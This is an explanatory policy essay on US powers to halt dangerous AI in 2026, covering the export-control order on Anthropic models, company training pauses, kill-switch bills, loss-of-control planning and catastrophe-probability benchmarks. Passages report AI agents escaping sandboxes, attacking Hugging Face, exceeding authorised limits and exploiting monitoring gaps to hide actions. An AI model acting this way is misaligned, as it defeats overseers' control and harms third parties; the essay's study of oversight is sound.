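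CNN identified the partner as Amazon, according to NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026). Amazon invests in Anthropic and sells it computing power, so it had no obvious reason to exaggerate the fault. But outsiders can't tell how serious the fault was because the government did not publish its evidence.

Commerce began to relax the order on 26 June, when it let some trusted American organisations use Mythos 5. It lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day. CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. Neither side gave details of any technical changes, so it is unclear whether Anthropic fixed a real danger or the danger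 was small all along.

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) describes such letters as fairly routine for chip sales to China but calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. Harvard Law Review points out that the letter cited a rule about military-intelligence uses by a defined set of countries, including China and Russia, yet applied to foreigners of every nationality.

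The main legal dispute is whether answering a question over the internet counts as exporting the model. The user receives an answer but never sees the weights. The Commerce Department has treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules, and in 2016 it said that potential access to a technology does not count as releasing it. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests many members thought existing law did not cover it.

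The government can argue that access to a model gives away part of the technology. A foreign laboratory can copy some of a model's abilities by asking it huge numbers of questions and training another model on its replies, a method called distillation. The Harvard Law Review essay finds this argument weak because the same rules do not treat releasing a program's machine-readable code to a foreigner as an export, even though an expert can laboriously reconstruct the original code from it. Rozenshtein suggests the government could instead treat specific dangerous answers as controlled technology. He finds the government's overall authority plausible, while the Harvard essay calls it novel and uncertain. A legal technology company sued on 23 June, a week before Commerce lifted the order.

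Even if a court accepted the government's reading, the government would not have a general power to switch models off. The letter restricted only foreign nationals, and Americans lost access because Anthropic did not know who its users were. A company that checked passports could obey a similar letter and keep serving Americans, and a team of only citizens and permanent residents could keep training the model. Rozenshtein also warns that a control on the weights alone might shut out some of the foreign researchers needed to fix the fault.

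The June letter showed that the government can get a cooperative company to withdraw a model the same evening. It also showed that an improvised power can look arbitrary. Rozenshtein reports that officials had no plans for similar controls on rival models with comparable cyber skills, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, whose department was fighting Anthropic in court, publicly celebrated the order. Anthropic says it supports a government power to block unsafe releases if a statute makes the process transparent and fair. Altman, whose company limited GPT-5.6 at the government's request that month, said he disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers".

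### When the companies stopped themselves

Every other known stoppage of a frontier system between June and October was a company's own decision.

| What stopped | When | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| Public access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 12 to 30 June | Commerce Department |
| OpenAI research runs that could execute code or reach the internet | From July, resuming in stages | OpenAI |
| OpenAI's training of models meant for release | Two weeks in the summer | OpenAI |
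| OpenAI's largest planned training run | Until 28 August | OpenAI |
| Anthropic's outside cyber tests and riskier training environments | Disclosed on 31 August; the training pause lasted several weeks | Anthropic |
| Training of OpenAI's most capable models | Late September to 1 October | OpenAI |
| Release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Shelved by 28 September | OpenAI |

During OpenAI's summer pauses, the largest training runs waited while smaller runs, other research and work on customer products continued, Fortune (2026) reports. One reason for the pauses was the attack on Hugging Face. The other was early evidence that GPT-6 Astra might reach "Critical", the top level of cyber risk in OpenAI's own safety framework, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber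 capabilities* (2026) adds that the company suspended internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. It used the time to better isolate its test environments and monitor more of what its models did.

The September pause followed a smaller escape, in which a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI then had teams of agents try to break out of their own restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed before resuming training.

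Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the shelved model, GPT-6.1 Astra, had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits during internal tests. Shelving the release protected the public from misuse by customers, but did not by itself stop OpenAI from running the model internally, where a loss of control would probably begin.

In its published accounts, OpenAI gives only its own safety reasons for the pauses and does not mention a government order. The government was among the small group that received Astra early in September, according to Fortune (2026). That access allowed it to test the system but gave it no veto.

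These pauses are good evidence that companies can restrain themselves. OpenAI delayed its most important product by several weeks, and it could stop one kind of training while continuing the rest, which an outside agency would find hard to do well. A company might also be slower to admit that it needs to stop if it expects officials to have the power to stop its work.

But OpenAI let tests continue through several warnings and stopped only after its agents had attacked someone else. It also decided for itself when to restart. Three weeks after training resumed, METR and Redwood Research reported weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions. OpenAI said it had repaired every flaw that affected its production safeguards. The two groups had not verified the repairs, and no law required anyone to check them before training resumed.

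### Whether existing law is enough

Jay Clayton thinks the government already has most of the tools it needs. In a CNBC interview on 30 September, four days before Trump named him to lead the Super Intelligence Force, he cited consumer protection and product liability laws, the Justice Department and other agencies, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*.

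Broad laws let prosecutors act on any harm that fits an existing offence, so Congress does not have to guess which models will be dangerous. The prospect of large damages also gives a company a reason to stop a risky project before anyone orders it to. Agencies are already using these laws. On the day Clayton spoke, an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the commission was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. The FTC can demand documents, so its investigation could produce evidence that companies would not report voluntarily.

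Most of these laws apply after harm has occurred, though. A court can make a company pay for a hospital's losses, but no company could pay for a catastrophe that killed millions of people, so the threat of damages deters the worst outcomes least. An FTC investigation can take years, and opening one does not suspend the product. The Justice Department's AI task force includes the FBI, which can move quickly, but the task force's founding memorandum is mainly about criminals and foreign states, according to National Law Review's summary.

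Clayton compared his approach to aviation, where the government promoted both the industry and its safety. Aviation law also lets the government ground aircraft it considers unsafe, and AI law has no similar power. In March 2019 the Federal Aviation Administration grounded Boeing's 737 MAX three days after its second fatal crash, before investigators had established the cause. The agency did not have to prove that Boeing had broken a law or convince a judge that the case involved foreigners.

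### Bills that would create a power to stop AI

Two bipartisan bills from July 2026 would give officials more power to stop dangerous AI systems. The AI Kill Switch Act, from Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would require companies to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful systems. The Department of Homeland Security could order them to use it after consulting the Commerce Department and intelligence officials. The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

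Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes gaps in the Kill Switch Act. The bill covers only systems that companies offer to others, and it excludes incidents during structured testing. It followed the attack on Hugging Face by days but might not have applied to it, because that attack began in a test and involved an unreleased model. The operator must also have earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous year. Read literally, that would exclude a new model such as Fable 5 in its first weeks, when testers and attackers are still discovering what it can do.

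A company that defied an emergency order would face penalties of up to $20 million a day. A company that barely met the revenue test would earn about $1.4 million a day from the system, so it could not afford to refuse for long. The FRONTIER Act's power is broader because it applies to development, but its "imminent" standard is hard to meet. In May 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents had reached the internet but had not yet attacked anyone, so officials would have struggled to show that a catastrophe was close.

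Some critics think a shutdown power would give false confidence or do harm. CyberScoop published an argument that kill switches are not a simple fix for unpredictable agents. *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, goes further. Attackers could target a shutdown mechanism and use it to turn off a model that power companies were using to defend themselves. An American kill switch also can't stop a model when someone else is running the weights.

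These are good reasons to protect the switch and to let officials start with partial restrictions, as Lieu's bill does. But a switch can reach every model still on its developer's servers, so they don't show that officials are better off without one. The idea also has wider support than slowing AI down does. Brett Guthrie, a Kentucky Republican who opposes a moratorium, said on 8 October that Congress needed to make sure companies had such switches, according to MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Say Slowing Down AI Development Is Not an Option*. Lieu, whom House Democrats have since elected caucus chair, wants his bill passed before this Congress ends in early January. In late November it was still in committee.

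### Planning for a loss of control

Legal authority is of limited use if officials haven't worked out who should contact whom in an emergency. In *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), Wasil and colleagues examined the government's readiness using three scenarios that seemed more hypothetical then than they do now: an AI system that escapes control, a foreign actor that steals a model's weights, and users who get around a public model's safeguards to obtain help with biological weapons. They found gaps in the government's ability to detect and respond to such threats and recommended planning in advance, as officials do for terrorism and pandemics.

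The government has practised for some AI emergencies. In June 2024 CISA held its first exercise on an AI security incident, with more than 50 specialists from agencies and companies. It held a second that September and published a playbook for sharing information in January 2025. These exercises dealt mainly with attacks on or through AI systems, in which an outsider is to blame and the developer wants help. If a developer loses control of its own system, however, it may be the source of the problem and may not yet believe that it is.

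The ordinary federal plan for cyber incidents would cover part of the response to a dangerous AI system. Under a 2016 presidential directive, the FBI leads in pursuing the attacker, and the Department of Homeland Security, now through CISA, helps the victims. But the plan does not specify who may tell an AI company to stop a training run, or who decides that it is safe to restart. The October 2026 federal guidance on AI incidents advises companies to test their shutdown mechanisms but leaves those decisions to the companies.

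A 2025 RAND report by Somani and colleagues, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, called for clearer definitions, agreed warning signs and closer coordination between governments and developers. A useful federal plan would turn these into specific instructions. It might require a call to CISA within an hour if a model is found copying its own weights, name the official who can ask cloud companies to freeze accounts, and list the foreign agencies to warn. Vinh Nguyen of the Council on Foreign Relations wants the Super Intelligence Force to work with the companies on notification procedures for major incidents.

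In a 2025 paper for RAND, Michael Vermeer considered drastic measures against an AI that had already spread around the world, including shutting down the global internet and disabling electronics with the electromagnetic pulse from a high-altitude nuclear explosion. He concluded that the available tools might not work and that some would themselves cause a catastrophe. A plan for loss of control therefore has to focus on the first hours, while most copies of the AI are still on computers whose owners will cooperate.

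### CISA and the protection of vital services

If officials fail to stop a system, they can still limit the damage. Much of this work belongs to CISA, which lost about a third of its roughly 3,300 employees in 2025. The administration defended the cuts by arguing that CISA had strayed from its main task, especially by working on election misinformation. A smaller agency could in principle concentrate on networks. But the losses went well beyond the misinformation staff, and if an AI-driven attack hit many utilities at once, CISA would need people to help each of them.

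The AI Action Plan of July 2025 told the Department of Homeland Security to set up an AI information-sharing and analysis centre. Banks and power companies already have such centres, through which competitors warn each other about attacks. If an AI agent broke into a water utility in Ohio, the centre could warn other utilities and AI developers about the agent's methods the same day. The centre would depend on its members noticing attacks, and small utilities often have no security staff to do so.

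Utilities can also prepare to run without the computers under attack. In December 2015 hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine, and engineers restored it within hours by driving to substations and operating the switches by hand. A utility that can do this can limit the harm before officials know whether the attacker is a person, a foreign state or an AI agent. It loses that ability if it removes its manual controls or no longer employs anyone who can use them. Federal agencies could therefore reduce the danger considerably by paying for spare equipment and regular drills.

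### A warning about cryptography

In November 2026 the US government received an AI-related warning before anyone was harmed. Anthropic had found a theoretical attack on lattice-based encryption, which hides information in mathematical structures with many dimensions. Cryptographers had expected this encryption to withstand even quantum computers. The discovery concerned the government's own plans because NIST had chosen lattice-based methods in 2024 for its main standards against quantum attacks. Anthropic shared drafts with independent cryptographers and the government before publishing on 30 November, according to NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026).

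Three independent researchers told NPR that the attack was completely impractical, because it would require a quantum computer with more atoms than the observable universe contains. The attack does not affect RSA, the older method widely used on the internet, and a fairly simple change could protect closely related lattice methods. Federal agencies and the companies issued their reassuring joint assessment two days after publication.

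Officials learned of the problem in time, and they didn't need to compel anyone to act, because the experts agreed and nothing had to be replaced urgently. The main failure was in communication. People spread rumours for days that AI companies had found a way to break modern encryption altogether, and an earlier official statement might have stopped the rumours.

A practical attack on encryption would be much harder to contain. CISA could direct civilian agencies to change their encryption, but banks, phone makers and hospitals would each have to change their own. In 2022 the government gave itself until 2035 to move its systems to encryption that resists quantum computers, and an attacker with a working method would not wait that long. A group of cryptographers who reviewed Anthropic's findings recommended combining methods that rest on different mathematics and building systems whose encryption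 can be replaced quickly. Organisations can start on both before knowing which method an AI model will break first.

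## Estimating the probability of catastrophe and setting a limit

How much the government should give up for the power to stop an AI system depends partly on how likely a catastrophe is. Published estimates run from below 0.01% to far above 20%, but they often cover different events and time periods.

### Who gives which number

The best-known recent estimate came from Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team. He personally put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%. He was replying to a post on X by Jacob Coxon, who had trained models at OpenAI and Anthropic and announced on 8 September 2026 that he was resigning and leaving the industry's race. Coxon wrote that AI's developers "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" within this decade, and Hubinger said he was correct. Coxon's post drew more than 150 million views in about two days,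 according to Fortune (2026).

GDN Online reports that Hubinger called the risk from existing models "low". He worried about systems that might soon develop and improve themselves, though he did not explain how they would kill everyone. The technology site tbreak found no technical forecast from Anthropic with the same figure.

Coxon gave no probability. People who put the chance at 1% and people who put it at 50% can both say that AI "could" kill everyone. According to The Daily Wire's *Only a Few People Win From AI Hysteria. Everyone Else Loses* (2026), he warned on Fox News that self-improving AI could gain the ability to take over the world this decade unless companies slow down. That is a weaker claim, since a system could have this ability and never use it.

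Other prominent people have given similar or higher estimates. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, puts the chance of human extinction at 10% to 20%, and that Elon Musk puts it at up to 20%. Dario Amodei of Anthropic gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", which could include disasters that most people survive.

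Surveys of larger groups produce lower typical figures. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 published AI researchers. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power within 100 years was 5%. The mean was 14.4% because a minority gave very high numbers. EA Crux Project's *The Case FOR AI Existential Risk* summarises these results. In a long forecasting tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute in 2022, AI specialists gave a median estimate of 3% for the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Superforecasters, people with unusually good records on shorter-term questions, gave 0.38%. Both sets of estimates predate the 2026 models and incidents, so the same people might answer differently now.

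| Who | Event | Period | Probability | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger | AI kills all humans | 10 years | Above 10% | Above 1.05% |
| Hinton | Human extinction | Not stated | 10–20% | — |
| Amodei | Things go "really, really badly" | Not stated | 25% | — |
| AI researchers, 2023 (median) | Extinction or similar loss of power | 100 years | 5% | 0.05% |
| AI specialists, 2022 (median) | Extinction | To 2100 | 3% | 0.04% |
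| Superforecasters, 2022 (median) | Extinction | To 2100 | 0.38% | 0.005% |

The last column spreads each risk evenly over its period. That is a simplification, especially for Hubinger, who thinks today's risk is low and expects it to rise.

Some sceptics give even lower figures. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has put the chance below 0.01%. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in a 2024 essay that these probabilities are too unreliable to guide policy. Insurers can count past car crashes and astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path, but human extinction caused by AI has no past cases to count and no accepted theory to calculate from, so forecasters rely on intuition. *Red teaming existential risk from AI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, says forecasts up to about five years ahead may be reasonable but longer ones are almost useless for policy. It adds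 that estimates should start from the base rate of human extinction, which is zero.

That zero is less reassuring than it sounds, because no one would have survived to record any other number. The record with advanced AI is also very short. If the chance of an AI catastrophe were 10% every year, there would still be about a 66% chance of going four years without one.

### Why the figures are so far apart

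Small changes in wording can change the answers a lot. In the 2023 survey, respondents asked about extinction or disempowerment from AI in general gave a median probability of 5%. A different group, asked about the same outcome happening because people could not control AI, gave a median of 10%. The second event is only one way for the first to happen, so it can't be more likely. If a policy depended on the difference between 5% and 10%, the wording of the question could determine the decision.

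Some alarming statements are also conditional. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who joined OpenAI's board in September, wrote that if people build superintelligence without more robust alignment, he expects them to permanently lose control of it, after which most people could die. A sceptic who thinks superintelligence is fifty years away could agree and still assign a tiny probability to catastrophe in the next decade. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how soon AI will improve itself, and less about what would happen if it did.

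The people who answer are not a random sample either. Fear of AI makes a person more likely to take a job in AI safety, and those who expect it to be harmless have fewer qualms about building it. Superforecasters avoid some of this selection, but they earned their records on questions such as elections, which are settled within months or a few years, and nobody has a track record of predicting extinction.

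Axios reports that Hubinger's post appeared weeks before a share offering that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion, and that some readers took the post for marketing. Saying that a product might end the world makes it sound powerful, but also makes it sound like something to regulate. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes Coxon, who had already left, denying that his warning was a "marketing stunt". Jensen Huang, who blamed the cybersecurity industry for the new fears according to Sanger and Volz, also has an interest in the debate, because he runs the company that sells most of the chips for training AI.

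In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, Newport recalls hearing in 2023 of a former OpenAI engineer who was certain, wrongly, that runaway self-improvement was only months away. That mistake is a good reason to doubt insiders who are certain about dates, but it does not make it safe to predict the opposite.

### The nuclear benchmark

American regulators already limit the risk of rare disasters in other industries. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses civilian reactors, adopted safety goals in 1986. For people living near a plant, the risk of dying promptly in a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1% of their risk from all other accidents. The commission set a similar goal for cancer deaths.

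Engineers can't easily measure those risks directly, so regulators also use a benchmark for an earlier step, damage to the reactor's core. In a 1990 memorandum, the NRC called a core damage probability below 1 in 10,000 per year of operation a "very useful subsidiary benchmark". NRC (1997) describes a second benchmark for accidents that release a large amount of radioactive material before people nearby can leave.

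Hubinger's estimate can be converted to an annual probability. If the chance of catastrophe is *p* every year, the chance of getting through ten years is (1 − *p*)^10. Setting this to 90% gives *p* = 1 − 0.9^(1/10), or about 1.05% a year, roughly a hundred times the nuclear benchmark of 0.01% a year.

That comparison is between all the world's AI and a single reactor. The United States has about 95 reactors, and if each were at the benchmark, the chance of core damage somewhere in the country would be about 0.95% a year, almost the same as Hubinger's figure. The larger difference is in the harm, because Hubinger is estimating the chance that everyone dies, while the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979 killed nobody immediately.

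The lowest figure in the table, the superforecasters' estimate, comes to about a 0.005% chance of human extinction per year. That is half the benchmark for damaging a single reactor core, but it is not obviously acceptable because extinction is a much greater harm.

But a nuclear estimate is much easier to check than Hubinger's. Suppose a plant loses outside power once in 50 years on average, and its backup systems then all fail one time in 1,000. The chance that it loses all power is 1 in 50,000 a year. Engineers can test the backup generators, look up how often similar ones have failed and correct the estimate. Hubinger was judging systems that nobody has built, so there are no component failure rates to check. Dividing his 10% by ten years and comparing the result with 1 in 10,000 makes his judgement look more like an engineering result than it is.

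NRC's *Nuclear Reactor Risk* requires regulators to consider uncertainties when they use the commission's numerical goals. A separate NRC memorandum states that these are "goals" and not limits, so a reactor slightly above the benchmark would not automatically have to close.

AI also has no natural equivalent of a benchmark per reactor-year. FAS's *AI Global Risk Framework for Policymakers Briefing Book* (2026) explains that a few actors historically controlled the most dangerous technologies, whereas AI spreads quickly across states, companies and other groups. Officials would have to decide whether to set a limit for each model, each company or the whole country. If they allowed each of 20 developers a 0.01% annual risk, the total annual risk would be about 0.2%.

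### One in a billion

Aviation's best-known limit is much smaller. The Federal Aviation Administration's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) says that each "catastrophic" failure condition, meaning one that kills two or more people and usually destroys the aircraft, should have an average probability of about one in a billion per flight hour, or less. This guidance is not binding, but it explains how to meet a binding regulation.

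According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, past accident rates implied about four accidents caused by aircraft systems in every 10 million flight hours. Safety experts aimed for fewer than one. They assumed that a large aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could cause a fatal accident, and divided the target among them to get a limit of one in a billion per flight hour for each. Officials can't set a limit for AI catastrophes this way, because there is no past rate to improve on.

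The rest of the FAA's guidance may be more useful for AI than the number. The FAA does not allow designs in which a single failure could cause a catastrophe, and it generally does not accept a calculation alone as proof that such a failure is improbable enough. By the same reasoning, an AI company should not rely on one filter to stop a model from helping with a biological weapon, even if the filter works 99.9% of the time in tests.

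The FAA also has a way to deal with risks it cannot calculate. An emergency evacuation can happen in so many ways that the agency considers its probability impossible to determine. It therefore exempts equipment such as emergency lighting from the probability rule and instead requires particular design features or demonstrations of reliability. AI regulators could likewise require, for example, a shutdown mechanism that works in a live drill, without first agreeing on how likely it is to be needed.

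### The one percent doctrine

Sanger and Volz compare Hubinger's figure with a less formal standard, the "1 percent doctrine" associated with Vice President Dick Cheney. After the 11 September 2001 attacks, officials feared that Pakistani scientists might help Al Qaeda develop a nuclear weapon. Cheney believed the government had to act even on a remote risk because the consequences would be so great. In the version the journalist Ron Suskind published in 2006, officials were to respond to a 1% chance as if it were a certainty.

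Under that rule, officials would have to treat Hubinger's 10% as a certainty. But the rule ignores how much a response costs and how likely it is to work, and it treats a 1% risk like a 90% risk. It can also lead to contradictory policies. An official might think there is at least a 1% chance that fast AI development causes a loss of control, and at least a 1% chance that slow development lets a hostile state get ahead. The official would then have to treat both as certain, which would mean slowing development and speeding it up at the same time.

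The nuclear and aviation rules are better models because they adjust the requirement to the size of the harm and the quality of the evidence.

### No federal number for AI

The main public federal documents on AI do not set a maximum acceptable probability of catastrophe. The classified cyber benchmark in the June order comes closest, but it determines only which models qualify for review, not which are too dangerous to release. The September accord does not state how much risk may remain either.

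The AI Risk Management Framework, voluntary guidance published by the Commerce Department's standards institute in 2023, explicitly leaves organisations to decide how much risk to tolerate. It advises them to stop development and deployment safely when catastrophic risks are present, until they can manage those risks. But it does not say how likely a catastrophe must be for that advice to apply, so two companies could follow the same advice and reach opposite decisions.

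A threshold may exist in a classified document, but developers who could not read it would have little use for it, and nobody outside the government could tell whether officials had followed it.

The industry has no common limit either. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes a statement by Jakub Pachocki, who leads research at OpenAI, that he expects and hopes for voluntary slowdowns "until shared safety bars are established". In August, IFP found that the government and frontier companies had not agreed on guidelines for an explosion in capabilities driven by automated AI research.

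### Limits on what a model can do

A limit can instead depend on what a model can do. For example, a company might have to strengthen its safeguards once its model can break into a well-defended network without help, and testers can check whether it can. A probability limit might require the company to stop when the annual chance of catastrophe passes 1 in 10,000, but the company and its critics could argue about that estimate indefinitely.

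The companies' own frameworks mostly work this way. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two main levels. A "High" model could make existing routes to severe harm more dangerous, and a "Critical" one could open new routes. Severe harm means killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a High model. If a model reaches Critical, the company has committed to halting further development until it has specified adequate protections.

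The framework applies the same levels to AI that speeds up AI research. A model is High if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. It is Critical if it can fully automate the research. One sign would be that OpenAI makes a model generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months.

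Google has two comparable levels. A model reaches one if it can replace any Google team working to improve AI, at about the same cost, and the other if AI has substantially sped up progress compared with the past. Google's published model card for Gemini 4 Argon lists both as not reached, according to the forecasting company FutureSearch (2026). FutureSearch gives about a 31% chance that Google will report reaching one before the end of 2027. Whether Google does depends on its models' abilities and on its willingness to announce the result.

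These limits have already influenced decisions. Evidence that GPT-6 Astra might reach Critical in cybersecurity contributed to OpenAI's summer pauses. But the company that wants to release the model also defines the limit, runs most of the tests, decides whether the model has crossed the limit, and can change the rules. OpenAI's 2025 version lets the company adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. That protects OpenAI from losing customers to a less careful company, but OpenAI may loosen its limit just when the industry is taking more risk.

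Capability limits still require judgments about probability. A company that requires extra safeguards for expert-level hacking but not for moderately skilled hacking has implicitly decided that moderately skilled hacking is unlikely enough to cause a disaster that it doesn't need them. The danger also depends on who has access to the model. The same model poses a much smaller risk with 50 vetted users than as a free download.

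### Thresholds for automated AI research

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing, which means deliberately slowing the riskiest AI development without necessarily halting it. IFP considers the term too vague and proposes tying it to a threshold.

1. CAISI would consult developers, chip companies and outside evaluators, then draft guidelines on which kinds of automated AI research pose severe risks and at what level.
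2. The guidelines would include "if-then" commitments, so that reaching a certain capability triggers an agreed precaution.
3. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would encourage it to move staff and computing power away from the risky research.
4. The company would use those resources to run existing models for customers, build new applications, make models safer or strengthen society's defences.

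For example, the threshold might be that AI agents plan and run experiments for a week without human review while capabilities improve five times faster than in 2026. A company that reached it might move half its research chips to drug discovery and better monitoring of its agents. These figures are invented because the report leaves the actual thresholds to CAISI.

Progress under such a rule could still be much faster than today. IFP wants to avoid daily jumps as large as the one in hacking ability that came with Anthropic's Mythos. It does not think the present level of automation justifies intervention, and it does not yet ask companies to commit to a fixed set of guidelines. The main benefit would be that officials and developers had worked out in advance what to do.

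A threshold could also appeal to people who disagree about the danger. Those who think AI will never automate its own research should expect the rule never to take effect, so they would give up little by agreeing to it. People who expect full automation by 2028, as leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic have suggested, would get a plan in time. IFP cites a simple METR model in which more than 99% of AI research tasks are automated by 2032.

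The proposal is weakest on measurement and enforcement. The government would mostly rely on the company to report that it was close to a threshold, and efforts to "encourage" a company may have little effect when it is on the verge of a huge commercial advantage. A fixed threshold could also leave very little time to respond. If the pace of research doubled every four months, a company at a quarter of the limit would reach it in eight months. Fist, Khan and colleagues, who support the proposal, write in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that they are not certain the benefits of pacing outweigh its drawbacks, especially if the government carries it out badly.

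### Acting on numbers nobody can verify

The case for acting starts from the size and permanence of the harm. With a world population of over eight billion, a precaution that lowers the chance of human extinction by 0.01 percentage points saves about 800,000 lives on average. Extinction also can't be corrected later, so the usual reason for waiting for better evidence doesn't apply. Ben Buchanan of Johns Hopkins University told Sanger and Volz that during exponential development it is only possible to respond "too early or too late".

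However, the same arithmetic can justify almost any policy, because a campaigner could make up a 0.01-percentage-point reduction in risk and claim the policy would save 800,000 lives. One safeguard is to ask whether a measure would be worthwhile across the full range of serious estimates. Better biological testing and a working shutdown mechanism are cheap enough to be worthwhile even at the superforecasters' estimate of 0.005% a year. A long ban on large training runs would delay new medicines and cost a great deal, so it would be justified only if the risk were closer to Hubinger's estimate and there were good reason to think the ban would reduce it.

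False alarms would be common even with a fairly good test. If 2 of the next 100 frontier models are dangerous, and a test catches both but wrongly flags one safe model in ten, about 10 of its 12 alarms will be false. Two weeks of extra checks on ten safe models may be reasonable if the test also catches two dangerous ones. Withdrawing all ten for a year would be much harder to defend, and officials might then ignore the next alarm.

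The 2003 invasion of Iraq is an extreme example of acting on a mistaken belief about a threat. The Bush administration justified it largely by claiming that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, which turned out not to exist. Nearly 4,500 American service members and more than 100,000 Iraqi civilians died. Slowing an AI project is far less drastic, but the invasion shows why the calculation should include the downsides of the response.

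Talk of catastrophe can also crowd out other work. RealClearWorld's *Stop the AI Panic* (2026) argues that such talk presents a false choice between ruin and salvation and hinders sector-specific rules, such as those on using AI to screen job applicants. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* says policymakers should spend most of their time on more urgent risks, but calls it crucial that they understand existential risk as AI approaches human abilities. That division of time made more sense in 2025, when Brookings proposed it, than it does now, after a year in which agents broke into other companies' systems. Some work now addresses both kinds of risk, since better monitoring of agents would prevent ordinary break-ins as well as a loss of control.

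Nuclear power is the critics' best example of a cautious rule doing harm. The White House (2025) complained in Executive Order 14300 that between 1954 and 1978 the United States authorised 133 reactors that were later completed, but that only two authorised since then have entered commercial operation. It blamed the NRC for guarding against the most remote risks without enough regard for the downsides of such caution. If strict rules keep a country burning coal, they may cause more deaths from air pollution than they prevent from radiation.

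The regulator was one of several causes. Construction costs rose, electricity demand grew more slowly than utilities had expected, and natural gas became cheap. The order's critics see value in an independent commission. John Burrows of the Wyoming Outdoor Council, a conservation group, warned that political changes to the NRC could weaken public support for new reactors, according to Inside Climate News' *Trump Signs Executive Orders to Boost Nuclear Energy, Reduce Oversight*.

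Regulators can also abandon a limit that no longer makes sense. The NRC worked on a guideline of one large radioactive release per million reactor-years, but stopped in 1993 because the number was stricter than the agency's own health goals required, according to NRC (1998). Other rules lasted longer, and the NRC did not propose removing what its chairman called "unnecessary conservatism" from its reactor regulations until 2026.

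AI changes much faster than reactors do, so an AI threshold should have an expiry date. Congress could let a threshold lapse after two years unless CAISI published evidence for keeping it, and could require an earlier review after a serious incident. Officials would then have to justify an outdated limit in public, and developers would know when they could next argue for a change.

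## What officials say when safety and leadership conflict

The officials who would decide whether the United States slows AI development argue about China, the motives of AI companies, and whether a government can both promote and police a technology. They rarely argue in numbers, though a risk threshold would require them to name one. Many believe American leadership is the best protection against dangerous AI. Others doubt the danger, think the country can have both safety and speed, or want caution to come first. Some hold more than one of these views.

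### Leadership as the safeguard

Jay Clayton told the Wall Street Journal on 3 October 2026 that "the risk of not being first is high," according to Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief to lead new White House AI task* (2026). Trump named him chairman of the Super Intelligence Force the next day. Clayton argued that falling behind would increase both known and unknown dangers, particularly from adversaries, and that a country in the lead could deal with them better. In a CNBC interview three days earlier, he had rejected a pause. According to Asianet Newsable, he thought it unwise for the United States to back away while other countries carried on.

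This argument is strong for hacking. If American developers are the first to build a model that can find serious flaws in power grid software, they can let utilities use it to repair the flaws before anyone else can exploit them. If a Chinese military laboratory builds such a model first, American utilities may learn about the flaws during an attack. The argument is weaker for loss of control, because whoever leads is the first to run systems more capable than any that people have controlled before, and can't learn from anyone else's mistakes.

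Trump talks more about the consequences of losing the AI race than about managing the risk. When a reporter asked him on 10 September whether he had any concerns about AI causing human extinction, he replied, "No, I don't have any." Constantin (2026), in *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules*, reports that he worried instead about the "very bad position" the country would be in if it did not win, and that he put the American lead over China at about a year. Four days later, on Truth Social, he called the warnings a "sick conspiracy" that pleased only China.

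Republican leaders in Congress made similar arguments that month, according to CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development*. A group of Democrats had asked House Speaker Mike Johnson to delay a recess to pass AI safeguards. Johnson answered on 13 September that the country would "lose the race to China" if Congress rushed rules into law. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas said that if there were going to be killer robots, "I'd rather they be American killer robots than Chinese killer robots."

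Cruz's joke assumes that the robots obey the country that built them. If they do, most Americans would share his preference. But if humans lose control of the robots, it matters little which country built them.

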